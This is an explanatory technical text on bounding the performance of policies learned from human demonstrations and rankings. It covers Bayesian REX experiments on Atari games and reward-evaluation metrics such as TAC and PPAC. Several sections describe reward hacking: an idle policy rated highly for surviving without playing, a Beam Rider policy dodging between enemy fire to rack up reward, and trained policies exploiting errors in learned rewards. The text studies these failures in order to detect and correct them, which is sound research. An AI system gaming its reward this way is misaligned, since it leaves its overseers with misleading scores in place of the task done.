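A raw loss has no natural unit, so a user can't easily say how much of it is acceptable. Trinh and colleagues divide it by the gap in performance between the best policy and one that picks actions at random. A normalised loss of 0 means the policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random. Their robot asks for demonstrations until the upper bound on the normalised loss falls below a threshold the user has chosen.

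Eleven people taught simulated robots in this way with a threshold of 0.3. They had to demonstrate an action in 22% of the states on a grid and 25% in a driving task. A simpler rule, which stopped when the learned policy hadn't changed for three demonstrations in a row, required demonstrations in 45% and 69% of the states. The participants rated the policies from the loss bound somewhat higher on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

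### Tests on grids and a simulated road

Before this method, one could bound the loss by comparing feature counts. If the demonstrator plays optimally, the loss is w·(Φ(demonstrator) − Φ(π)). The worst possible w, with absolute values that add up to one, puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap:

worst-case bound = the largest |Φ_j(demonstrator) − Φ_j(π)| over all features j

For example, if the demonstrator's counts are (5, 3, 1) and the policy's are (4, 3, 3), the bound is 2. The bound is quick to compute, but it assumes the reward function that makes the policy look worst, even if that function is very improbable given the demonstrations. It also needs complete demonstrations, whereas Bayesian inference can use isolated actions.

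Brown and Niekum compared the bounds on 200 random nine-by-nine grids. Each square had one of eight features, and the agent moved in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The worst-case bound was always above the true loss. The posterior bounds were much closer to the true loss and almost always above it.

In another test on such grids, the policy being scored came from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which imitates the expert's feature counts. This algorithm also has a theoretical bound, published by Syed and Schapire in 2008. The table shows the average bound after one, five and nine demonstrations, and how often the bound exceeded the true loss.

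| Bound on the loss | 1 | 5 | 9 | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile of the posterior | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% quantile of the posterior | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. At these sample sizes it was uninformative. The reward of any square lay between −1 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 every return lay between −10 and 10. The loss could therefore never exceed 20, but the bound was 47.53.

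The posterior bound also has to work for bad policies, since it is meant to detect them. Brown and Niekum altered optimal policies to choose a wrong action in up to 64 of the 81 squares. With one demonstration, the bounds became less reliable as the policies got worse, except at the very conservative 99% quantile. With nine demonstrations, the bounds held more than 95% of the time even for the worst policies.

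A wrong assumption about the demonstrator hurt the bound's reliability more. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time but the model's confidence parameter was 50, which implies near-perfect play, the bound was often below the true loss. With the parameter between 1 and 10, the bound was reliable again and still tighter than the worst-case bound.

For the driving test, Brown and Niekum built three policies of obviously different quality, without specifying a true reward, and tried to rank them from a single demonstration. In its 100 steps, the demonstrator changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. The *right-safe* policy avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the *on-road* policy ignored other cars, and the *nasty* policy tried to hit them.

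| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% quantile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| On-road | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Nasty | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranked the right-safe policy last, though it was the only safe one of the three. The car is in some lane at every step but collides only occasionally, so the policy's habit of staying in one lane produced the largest gap in feature counts. The posterior bound ranked all three policies correctly, because the demonstrator's actions near other cars made reward functions that ignore collisions improbable. However, the gap between the top two policies was small, and the hand-built features included collisions, which learned features might not.

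### How bad are the bad cases?

The 5% lower bound is the cutoff for the worst 5% of scores, and it doesn't depend on how far below it those scores fall. Suppose two policies each score 10 under 96 of 100 sampled reward functions. Under the other four, the first policy scores −1 and the second scores −1,000. The fifth-lowest score is 10 for both, so they have the same 5% lower bound.

The *tail average*, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean of the worst 5% of scores. For the milder policy it is (4 × −1 + 10) / 5 = 1.2, and for the other policy it is (4 × −1,000 + 10) / 5 = −798. The tail average is never higher than the lower bound at the same percentage.

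Textbooks often define it as the mean of all scores at or below the 5% lower bound. This fails when many scores are tied, as they are here, since all 100 scores are at or below 10. Brown, Niekum and Petrik use a definition that works for any sample:

CVaR = the maximum over σ of ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / 0.05 )

X is the policy's score under a reward function drawn from the posterior, E is the average over those functions, and (σ − X)₊ is the shortfall below σ, or zero if there is none. For the policy with the terrible scores, the maximum is at σ = 10. The average shortfall there is 0.04 × 1,010 = 40.4, so the maximum value is 10 − 40.4/0.05 = −798, as before.

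They give two more reasons to prefer the tail average. The quantile violates a standard consistency rule for risk measures, and finding the policy with the best quantile is computationally intractable in general, while finding the one with the best tail average is not. But a few extreme reward functions can dominate a tail average, and a sampler draws those least often. The quantile is less sensitive to sampling errors in that extreme tail because it ignores how far scores fall below it, which is also why it misses disasters.

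### Uncertain rewards and random rewards

The spread of the scores reflects only *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the reward function, and not *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance events in the game. Suppose one Breakout policy always breaks 50 bricks, and another breaks either none or 100 with equal probability. If the other features are the same too, the two policies have the same average feature counts and so the same score under every reward function. Their 5% lower bounds are therefore identical, although the second policy breaks no bricks in half of its games.

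The reward itself can also be random. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) try to infer how much it varies. In one of their tests, an agent on a five-by-five grid could walk to either of two goals. One gave a reliable reward, while the other drew its reward from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The risk-averse agent went to the reliable goal in nine of ten recorded runs.

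From these runs, Wu and colleagues' method recovered both goals and the variance of the risky one. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning estimated the mean rewards reasonably well, apart from some falsely high values in one corner, but missed the variance. It evaluates the expert's actions by their expected returns, so two random rewards with the same mean explain the behaviour equally well. Wu and colleagues instead compare whole distributions of returns. They look for rewards under which the expert's return is no more likely than the learner's to fall below any given value.

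A Bayesian posterior over the risky goal's reward might also have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, but its variance would represent uncertainty about the reward. More feedback could narrow the posterior to a single number, whereas the slot machine's payouts would still vary however much feedback was given.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% probability that Brown and colleagues ask of their bound can mean two things, depending on what varies.

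A 95% bound in the usual statistical sense treats the true reward as fixed and the data as varying. If we collected new data many times and computed a new bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would hold. Statisticians call this *coverage*, and the bound by Thomas and colleagues for policies with recorded rewards has it. Bayesian REX instead computes a *credible bound*. Given the observed data, 95% of the posterior probability belongs to reward functions under which the policy does at least as well as the bound. Trinh and colleagues make this explicit by writing their probability as conditional on the demonstrations.

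The two can differ greatly. Suppose the 100 reward functions, four of which give the policy a score of −1,000, are equally probable beforehand and the feedback doesn't distinguish between them. The 5% lower bound is then 10 however often we repeat the experiment. This bound always holds if the true reward is one of the other 96, but never holds if it is one of the four, and repeating the experiment won't reveal the problem.

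This bound holds 96% of the time, averaged over all 100 possible truths. More generally, the true reward has at least a 95% posterior probability of satisfying the bound for every set of data, so the bound holds at least 95% of the time across all sets of data. This argument requires that the true reward is drawn from the prior and that the feedback follows the assumed model.

The grid tests came close to meeting both conditions. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior and drew the true weights at random from the same set of vectors that their sampler explored. The 98% in their results therefore shows that the computation works. It is weaker evidence about how the method would do with a person, whose reward wasn't drawn from a prior. The failures with the wrong confidence parameter also show that the method can fail when the model of the feedback is wrong.

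Other researchers aim for coverage directly. *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a confidence interval for the value of the best policy, with coverage that approaches the stated level as the data grow. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) estimates policy values when the reward has to be inferred from behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the behaviour equally well, so it selects one using a convention called a normalisation. An interval based on this convention reflects sampling error, but not the differences among the reward functions that the convention ruled out.

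## Policies that the posterior rates wrongly

The posterior can overrate a policy, ranking it higher than the true reward would, or underrate it. Either error can affect the posterior mean score, the 5% lower bound or both. If only the mean is too high, the lower bound reveals the problem. If only the lower bound is too low, a cautious user rejects a good policy. If both are too high, neither score reveals the problem.

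All three cases come from a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, who scored policies for five Atari games and compared the results with the hidden game scores. For each game, they trained an agent on the real game score and saved it at four stages, A to D, from worst to best. They also scored an *idle policy*, which never acts (No-Op in the paper). For some games, they added a *MAP policy*, trained on the most probable reward function in the posterior, and a policy trained on the average reward function. The posterior's scores aren't in game points, so only the order of the policies is comparable.

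### One idle policy in five games

In Beam Rider, the player steers a spaceship and shoots enemies.

| Beam Rider | Game score | Steps | Mean | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480.6 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| B | 703.4 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| C | 1,828.5 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
| D | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Idle | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |

The mean and the lower bound both rank policies A to D correctly. The idle policy has the highest mean, although it never hit anything and stayed in the game until the emulator timed out. Its lower bound is far below A's, so anyone who checked the bound would reject it.

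The lower bound was much less useful in Breakout.

| Breakout | Game score | Steps | Mean | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 203 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 15.8 | 608 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| C | 27.7 | 849 | 10.6 | 5.8 |
| D | 41.2 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| MAP | 401.0 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Idle | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

Here the idle policy never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues describe its lower bound of 1.0 as low, but it is still higher than the 0.5 given to A, which breaks a brick or two. The lower bound also underrates the MAP policy, which scored almost ten times as much as D. The MAP policy's mean is rightly the highest in the table, but its lower bound is by far the worst, so choosing by the lower bound would mean rejecting the best player.

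In Seaquest, the submarine game, neither score gave any warning.

| Seaquest | Game score | Steps | Mean | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 338.6 | 1,078 | 24.3 | 10.8 |
| B | 827.2 | 2,214 | 53.6 | 24.1 |
| C | 872.2 | 2,249 | 56.0 | 25.4 |
| D | 887.6 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Idle | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

The idle policy's lower bound is more than 30 times that of any policy that plays. C and D are also in the wrong order, but their game scores are so close that the error hardly matters.

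The other two games did not have this problem. Enduro is a car race in which the player gains a point for each car they pass and loses one for each car that passes them. In Space Invaders, the player shoots rows of descending aliens.

| Policy | Enduro: game score | Mean | 5% lower bound | Space Invaders: game score | Mean | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.3 | 324.7 | 48.2 | 195.3 | 45.1 | 20.6 |
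| B | 26.0 | 328.9 | 52.0 | 436.0 | 108.9 | 48.7 |
| C | 145.0 | 424.5 | 135.8 | 575.2 | 148.7 | 63.6 |
| D | 199.8 | 526.2 | 192.9 | 598.2 | 150.5 | 63.8 |
| Trained on average reward | 496.7 | 1,206.9 | 547.5 | 1,143.7 | 417.4 | 171.7 |
| MAP | 133.6 | 395.2 | 113.3 | 928.0 | 360.2 | 145.0 |
| Idle | 0 | 245.9 | −31.7 | 0 | 18.8 | 3.8 |

Both scores rank every policy correctly. But idling doesn't prolong either game much. An idle ship in Space Invaders soon gets shot, after 504 steps on average, and the idle car's race lasts 3,322 steps, about as long as policy A's.

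The labels "MAP" and "trained on average reward" are uncertain because the paper uses them inconsistently. Its main results table gives the Enduro policy trained on the average reward 487.7 points and the MAP policy 135.0. Two appendix tables swap the two policies' scores, in Enduro and in the other four games. Brown's dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), repeats the discrepancy. The Enduro ratings above agree with the main table, but the text next to them in the paper describes the MAP policy as the strong one. Each row still pairs a policy's ratings with its own game score, so the comparison is valid even if the labels are wrong. In Breakout, the two policies' average scores differ by less than three points.

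### Long runs multiply small rewards

A policy's mean score is the average number of steps per run times the average reward per step. Dividing the idle policy's mean score by its average number of steps shows where its high scores come from.

| Game | D: mean per step | Idle: mean per step | Idle: lower bound per step | Length of idle run relative to D's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 0.019 | 0.001 | −0.016 | 34 times |
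| Breakout | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 7 times |
| Seaquest | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 44 times |
| Enduro | 0.135 | 0.074 | −0.010 | 0.9 times |
| Space Invaders | 0.177 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.6 times |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy earned about one nineteenth of D's reward per step, but its run lasted 34 times as long. An error of 0.01 in the reward per step adds 10 points to a game of 1,000 steps and almost 1,000 points to a run of 99,994.

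The problem is worse in Seaquest, where the average reward function gave the idle policy as much reward per step as D, which played well. Even dividing every score by the length of the run wouldn't have put the idle policy last.

The lower bound scales with length in the same way. The screen changes little while the agent idles, so its score under each reward function is roughly the number of steps times a fixed reward per frame. If more than 5% of the sampled reward functions make that reward clearly negative, the lower bound for a long idle run is very low. If nearly all of them make it positive, the bound is very high. The bound worked in Beam Rider because enough of the sampled functions penalised idling, and it failed in Seaquest because too few did.

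This also makes the Breakout result look worse. The idle run lasted 7,000 steps, but the paper's tables for ensembles and dropout list 99,994 steps for the same policy. At the same reward per step, a run of 99,994 steps would have a mean of about 589 and a lower bound of about 14, which would put it above D on both scores, as in Seaquest.

An earlier version of the experiment, from 2019, gave a different result. Brown and Niekum ran the idle Breakout policy for the full 99,994 steps and got a mean of 6,256.2 but a lower bound of −134.9, the lowest of any policy they tested. Their MAP policy, which scored 419.7 points, had the highest lower bound, 75.7. They had trained the features on the rankings alone, scaled the weights differently and used a uniform prior. The 2020 version excluded reward functions that give the worst recorded game a negative return, which may have removed many of those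 that penalise idling. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell which caused the different result.

### Why the posterior favours survival

Atari players who do better usually also last longer, so the rankings can't distinguish a reward for playing well from a reward for lasting longer unless some recorded game shows one without the other. The features also make it easy for an inferred reward function to reward elapsed time. When Brown and colleagues plotted the Breakout features over a game, breaking a brick often caused a small spike, but many features changed steadily as the game went on and so tracked elapsed time. One of the pre-training tasks was to estimate the time between two states, which encourages such features.

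Brown tested how well agents score when trained only to survive, with a reward of +1 for every step. In Beam Rider, such an agent scored 5,584 points, compared with 2,216 for the best demonstration in that experiment. Agents trained this way also beat the best demonstration in Breakout (69 to 59) and Q*bert (17,074 to 850), but they scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest. Brown explains that in these last two games an agent can prolong the episode indefinitely by doing nothing, although the idle Enduro runs above ended after 3,322 steps.

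Survival is therefore a sensible guess at the reward in several of these games, and a posterior can reasonably give it weight. But the guess is wrong for exactly those policies that survive without playing.

It also weakens what looks like the most encouraging result, the correct ordering of A to D. Ranking these policies by game length alone gives the right order in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, but ties A and B in Enduro and swaps C and D in Space Invaders. The posterior ranked these four policies about as well as game length did. We need runs of equal length to find out whether it captures anything else.

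### Human players and runs of equal length

One of the paper's authors played Beam Rider in four different ways, for 1,000 steps each.

| Behaviour | Game score | Mean | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 1,092 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Tries but plays badly | 396 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| Moves and fires constantly, but tries not to hit enemies | 176 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Doesn't shoot and seeks enemy bullets | 0 | 6.6 | 0.8 |

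Both scores give the right order. The third player is the most informative, because a reward for moving and shooting would have given a high rating to someone who fires constantly without trying to hit anything. The posterior must have captured something closer to hitting enemies and staying out of their fire. However, there was only one run of each kind, by a person who knew what the test was for.

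Four Enduro runs of 3,325 steps each also came out in the right order. The means were 246.7 for a good driver, 230.0 for one who alternately passed cars and let them pass, 190.8 for one who stayed beside the last car, and 148.4 for one who kept ramming other cars. But the good driver passed a net 177 cars, while checkpoint A, with a game score of 7.3, has a mean of 324.7. If the same posterior produced both sets of ratings, the order was right within each group but badly wrong between them.

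Space Invaders shows the effect of length most directly, because the experimenters scored the same human games twice, first in full and then cut to the first 600 steps.

| Behaviour | Game score | Steps | Mean, whole game | 5% lower bound, whole game | Mean, 600 steps | 5% lower bound, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 22.8 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 25.9 | 34.6 | 15.0 |
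| Fires rapidly without dodging | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 18.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 |
| Shoots own shelters | 80 | 712 | 47.0 | 20.6 | 33.0 | 13.3 |
| Dodges without shooting | 0 | 722 | 45.1 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 11.9 |
| Hides behind a shelter | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 39.0 | 32.4 | 13.8 |
| Fires but misses on purpose | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 11.3 |
| Seeks enemy bullets | 0 | 266 | 0.5 | −13.2 | – | – |

Over whole games, hiding and missing on purpose rank above every behaviour except good play. The player who fired without dodging scored 210 points but died early, and had a lower mean than the player who only dodged. After the cut, the three best players rank in the top three on both scores.

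The posterior therefore did reward hitting aliens, but this reward was a small part of the total. Over 600 steps, the player who missed on purpose still earned 63% as much as the good player. That difference disappears if the run of the player who misses lasts much longer than the good player's.

Cutting every run to the same length is a good diagnostic but a poor general remedy. It ignores everything a policy does after the cut, which was half of the good player's play. Staying alive is also valuable in Space Invaders, because a player has to be alive to shoot.

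### A good imitator above a better player

The posterior can still rate policies wrongly when it scores them over equal lengths of play. Brown and colleagues scored the first 2,000 steps of three Beam Rider policies: one trained on the real game score, the MAP policy, and a reward-hacking policy from an earlier version of the method. The reward-hacking policy alternated between pressing left and right to keep the ship between two of the enemies' lines of fire, where it could survive for a very long time without doing anything useful.

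| Policy | Game score | Mean | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game score | 2,135.2 | 36.7 | 19.5 |
| MAP | 649.4 | 68.1 | 38.1 |
| Reward hack | 2.2 | 28.8 | 10.2 |

The MAP policy scored less than a third as many points as the policy trained on the game score, yet its mean and lower bound are both nearly twice as high. Length can't explain this. More likely, the ratings are high because reinforcement learning trained the policy to do well under one of the posterior's own reward functions. If many functions in the sample share an error, this training will tend to find behaviour that exploits it, making both the mean and the lower bound too high. A feature missing from the network could produce the same pattern.

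The paper counts the hack's last-place ranking as a success, but the cut at 2,000 steps removed the hack's main advantage. The hack earned 0.0144 per step, and at that rate a 4,000-step run would match the mean of checkpoint D in the first table. It is unknown whether the lower bound would have exposed the hack over a full game.

### Strong play outside the data

The Breakout MAP policy has a very low lower bound for a different reason. The best of the twelve ranked games scored 32 points, and Brown and colleagues point out that no player in them reached the top layers of bricks. The rankings are therefore consistent with a human who only wants the lower layers hit. The MAP policy scores 401 points, so it spends much of its time in situations the ranked games don't cover, and the disagreement between the sampled reward functions adds up over its long games. The lower bound is −370.2 over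 8,780 steps, or about −0.04 per step.

Something similar happened with Enduro in 2019. The best policy Brown and Niekum tested scored 569.7 points and had the highest mean, 208.6, but the lowest bound, −176.5. Checkpoint A scored only 7.7 points but had a slightly better bound, −163.0. Brown and Niekum suspected that their features had overfitted to the rankings and planned to add other pre-training tasks. The 2020 version added them.

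A policy can play much better than the demonstrations and still have a high lower bound. The best demonstrations scored 84 points in Enduro and 600 in Space Invaders. The strongest policies evaluated in these games in 2020 scored 497 and 1,144, and they also had the highest lower bounds. More of the same behaviour, such as passing more cars or shooting more aliens, is probably easier for the posterior to rate than play in a part of the game that no demonstration reached.

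A low bound alone therefore doesn't show whether a policy is bad. The idle Beam Rider policy, which is useless, and the Breakout MAP policy, which is excellent, both have a high mean and a very negative bound. We can infer from the scores that the sampled reward functions disagree about a policy, but someone has to watch it play to judge whether it is good.

### Ensembles and dropout

Brown and colleagues ran the same tests with their ensemble of five networks and with dropout. The table shows the number of games in which each method ranked the idle policy below A, the weakest policy that plays, and the number in which it ranked A to D in the correct order.

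| Method | Idle below A, by mean | Idle below A, by lower bound | A to D in order, by mean | A to D in order, by lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Ensemble | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Dropout | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Dropout is the best of the three at ordering A to D but the worst at detecting idling. In Seaquest, it gave the idle policy a mean of 16,211 and a lower bound of 10,479, compared with 280 and 214 for D. In Breakout, the idle policy's lower bound was 3,912 and D's was 28.5. Dropout also rated idling above D on both scores in Enduro (1,084 to 663 by mean). The idle run there was slightly shorter than D's, so the error must come from the reward per step. However, dropout gave the strong Breakout policies good lower bounds (77.3 and 73.8), whereas Bayesian REX gave the MAP policy −370.2.

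The ensemble made nearly the opposite mistakes. It put the idle policy below A everywhere, but it also gave low scores to good policies whose games lasted long. In Breakout and Seaquest, A had the highest mean, although it was the worst policy that played. The MAP policy's mean in Breakout was −3,168.5. In Space Invaders, the ensemble's means were good, but its lower bounds for the two strongest policies, about −390, were below the idle policy's −311.9.

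These lower bounds also measure slightly different things for the three methods. Bayesian REX scores a policy's average feature counts, so the spread in its scores comes only from the reward functions. For the other two methods, the experimenters scored each game separately, so the spread also includes chance differences between games. In the ensemble, for example, they subtracted each network's average score for A from all of that network's scores, so every network gives A an average of zero. A's lower bound in Beam Rider is still −119.5, entirely because of chance differences between games.

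Subtracting a baseline doesn't put the networks on a common scale either, so a network with large outputs can dominate the average of the five. On this evidence, none of the methods is reliable enough to use alone. But the ensemble and Bayesian REX tended to fail on different policies, so a large disagreement between them would be a reason to look at some recorded games.

### Testing a reward function on policies with a known order

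The experimenters found the Atari errors only because they knew the game scores. When the true reward is unknown, a common test is to train a policy on the learned reward function and see how well the policy performs, though the training takes a lot of computation. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, warns against relying on any single test, because the link between a reward model and the final policy's performance is unclear. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Ou and colleagues, adds that unstable training can make a good reward function look bad, and that a policy can make a flawed one look good by exploiting its errors.

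A cheaper test compares rankings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how well a reward function reproduces a human's preferences between pairs. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of policy pairs that the reward function and the human rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts those tied only in the human's preferences. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. Ranking the five Beam Rider policies from the first table by mean score puts the six pairs among A to D in the right order and the four pairs that include the idle policy in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. Ranking them by lower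 bound puts all ten pairs in the right order, so the coefficient is 1.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers this measure to training a policy because it covers the ranking of all trajectories, not only those at the top. But to choose a policy, we need the top of the ranking to be right. If there were twenty correctly ordered checkpoints instead of four, and the idle policy still ranked first, the coefficient would be 0.81 and we would still pick the idle policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly argues that ranking accuracy, the usual measure for the reward models that train language models, is too coarse because different reward errors affect training in different ways.

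Wang and colleagues test a reward function on a whole sequence of policies, each better than the last. They start from pairs of trajectories in which the preferred one comes from an expert and the rejected one from a weaker policy. Their method, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), works as follows:

1. Estimate from the expert's trajectories how valuable each action is if the expert takes over afterwards. Call this Q_E(s,a).
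2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve it in small steps. Each step multiplies the probability of action a in state s by exp(Â(s,a)/α) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Â(s,a) is Q_E(s,a) minus the average of Q_E over the current policy's own actions, and α controls the size of the step.
4. Keep K policies from along the way, play each one from the recorded starting states, and rank them by their returns under the reward function being tested.
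5. Compute the rank correlation between this ranking and the known order, and average it over the starting states.

For example, suppose Q_E is 2 for one action and 0 for another, and the current policy picks each with probability 1/2. The average is 1, so with α = 1 the step multiplies the two probabilities by e and 1/e, before renormalizing. The better action's probability rises to 88% after one step and 98% after two. Wang and colleagues prove that every step improves the policy under the true reward if Q_E is exact.

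The method was tested on two tasks. In one, an agent on a small grid had to fetch a key and open a door. In the other, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" had to run. Each task had five reward functions of decreasing quality.

| Reward function | PPAC, grid | TAC, grid | PPAC, running | TAC, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True reward plus bonuses that cancel | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
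| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Constant (grid) or random (running) | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 | −1.00 |

TAC did not distinguish the first four reward functions, since all of them rated the expert above the weaker policy. PPAC did, because the intermediate policies are closer together, so a misplaced bonus is more likely to reverse the order of some of them. Other ways of making the sequence of policies worked less well. Adding increasing noise to an imitation of the expert gave the true reward on the grid a score of only 0.83, below the 0.91 for the reward with a small unrelated bonus. Using stages of a standard imitation algorithm gave the first three reward functions in the running task the same score, 0.98.

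The last row is odd, because an uninformative reward should produce a correlation near zero. On the grid, episode length is a plausible explanation. Better policies reach the goal sooner, so a positive constant at every step gives them a lower total, which almost exactly reverses the ranking. This is the Atari problem with the sign changed. So the paper's claim that PPAC is unaffected by constants added to the reward can't hold for tasks in which good play ends the episode early. The −0.93 for a random reward in the running task is harder to explain.

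PPAC wouldn't work well with the twelve Atari games, because it assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal player, and the best Breakout demonstration scored only 32. Wang and colleagues also warn that errors in Q_E undermine the guaranteed order when data are scarce, and that a high result supports a reward function only within the range of behaviour that the trajectories cover. All the test policies lie on a path from the weaker policy to the expert, much as A to D lie on the path of one agent's training. A reward function can rank every policy on that path correctly and still put an idle policy first, as the Beam Rider means did, so the test set has to include policies that avoid the task as well as policies that do it badly.

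## Ranking a misrated policy and sampling again

When the posterior puts a policy in the wrong place, the most direct repair is to show a person how the policy behaves and add their judgement to the data. Brown and colleagues tried this in two of their five Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. The procedure has six steps:

1. Notice the misrating. Someone watches a highly rated policy play, or scores a policy they already know to be useless, such as the idle one.
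2. Record a rollout of the policy, or part of one.
3. Ask a person to place the rollout in the existing ranking.
4. Pass the rollout's frames through the frozen network, add up the feature counts, and pair the rollout with every trajectory already in the ranking.
5. Run the sampler again on the old and new pairs together.
6. Multiply the new weight vectors by each policy's feature counts to rescore all the policies.

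Twelve ranked games make 66 pairs. A thirteenth trajectory brings the total to 78, and a fourteenth brings it to 91. The person ranking them doesn't have to compare every pair. They can place a new rollout among twelve games in at most four comparisons by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. The policies' feature counts stay the same because the network is frozen, and at the speed Brown and colleagues report, 200,000 sampling steps take about ten minutes on a laptop.

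### How a new pair moves the posterior

Let d be the feature counts of the better trajectory in a pair minus those of the worse one. A weight vector w agrees with the label if w·d is positive. The vectors for which w·d is zero form a flat boundary through the origin. Bayesian REX keeps w at length one, so the possible weights form a sphere, and the boundary from each new pair cuts this sphere in half.

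The cut is soft, because the Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes. With β = 1, the likelihood of the label is

P(label | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d)), where w·d = |d| sin θ

Here |d| is the length of d, and θ is the angle between w and the boundary, taken as negative when w is on the wrong side. A longer d makes the likelihood fall more steeply.

In the toy shooting game, the active policy's feature counts were (10, 10) and the idle policy's were (0, 100), so ranking the active run above the idle one gives d = (10, −90), with a length of about 91. This ranking has a probability of 17% under a unit weight vector one degree on the wrong side, and 0.04% under one at five degrees. If both runs were a tenth as long, the probability at five degrees would be 31%. Ranking long rollouts therefore rules out almost all weight vectors on the wrong side, while ranking short clips only makes them somewhat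 less likely.

The twelve pairs from one new rollout also come from a single judgement, but the likelihood treats them as independent observations. If an idle run lasts far longer than the ranked games, its feature counts are much larger than theirs. The twelve differences in feature counts then point in nearly the same direction, so the likelihood multiplies twelve similar factors. A vector that gives each pair a probability of 17% gives all twelve together a probability of less than one in a billion. If the person ranks the rollout incorrectly, the sampler counts that mistake up to twelve times.

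### The toy example after one label

The toy posterior had four equally likely weight vectors. The table shows what happens after a person ranks an average idle run below an average active one.

| Weights (per target, per 100 steps) | Active score minus idle score | Likelihood of the label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | −35 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| (1, 0.4) | −26 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| (1, 0.3) | −17 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| (1, −0.4) | 46 | 1 |

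Nearly all the probability moves to the last vector. The idle policy's mean score falls from 20 to −40, and the active policy's falls from 12 to 6, so the active policy now correctly ranks higher.

This calculation reweights the old sample by multiplying each vector's probability by the likelihood of the new label and rescaling the results to add up to one. That is quicker than running the sampler again, but it leaves only one usable vector, so the idle policy's mean and lower bound are both −40. The value of survival looks certain, although any survival weight below 1/9 is consistent with the label. For example, the active policy scores 10.5 and the idle one 5 under (1, 0.05), and they score 9 and −10 under (1, −0.1). Neither vector was in the old sample, and reweighting can't add them.

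Reweighting works when much of the sample already fits the new label. A label that corrects a misrated policy doesn't fit most of the sample, because the policy was misrated as a result of most sampled reward functions scoring it wrongly. A new random walk can explore the region that the old sample barely covered.

### Breakout with two added games

Brown and colleagues added one rollout of the MAP policy, which they ranked above the twelve original games, and one of the idle policy, which they ranked below them.

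| Breakout | Game score | Mean before | Mean after | 5% lower bound before | 5% lower bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 18.3 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 26.3 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| MAP | 401.0 | 98.2 | 606.8 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 41.2 | −5.0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

After the correction, the means and the lower bounds both rank all six policies correctly. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficients rose from 0.47 and 0.2, respectively, to 1, which indicates a perfect ranking.

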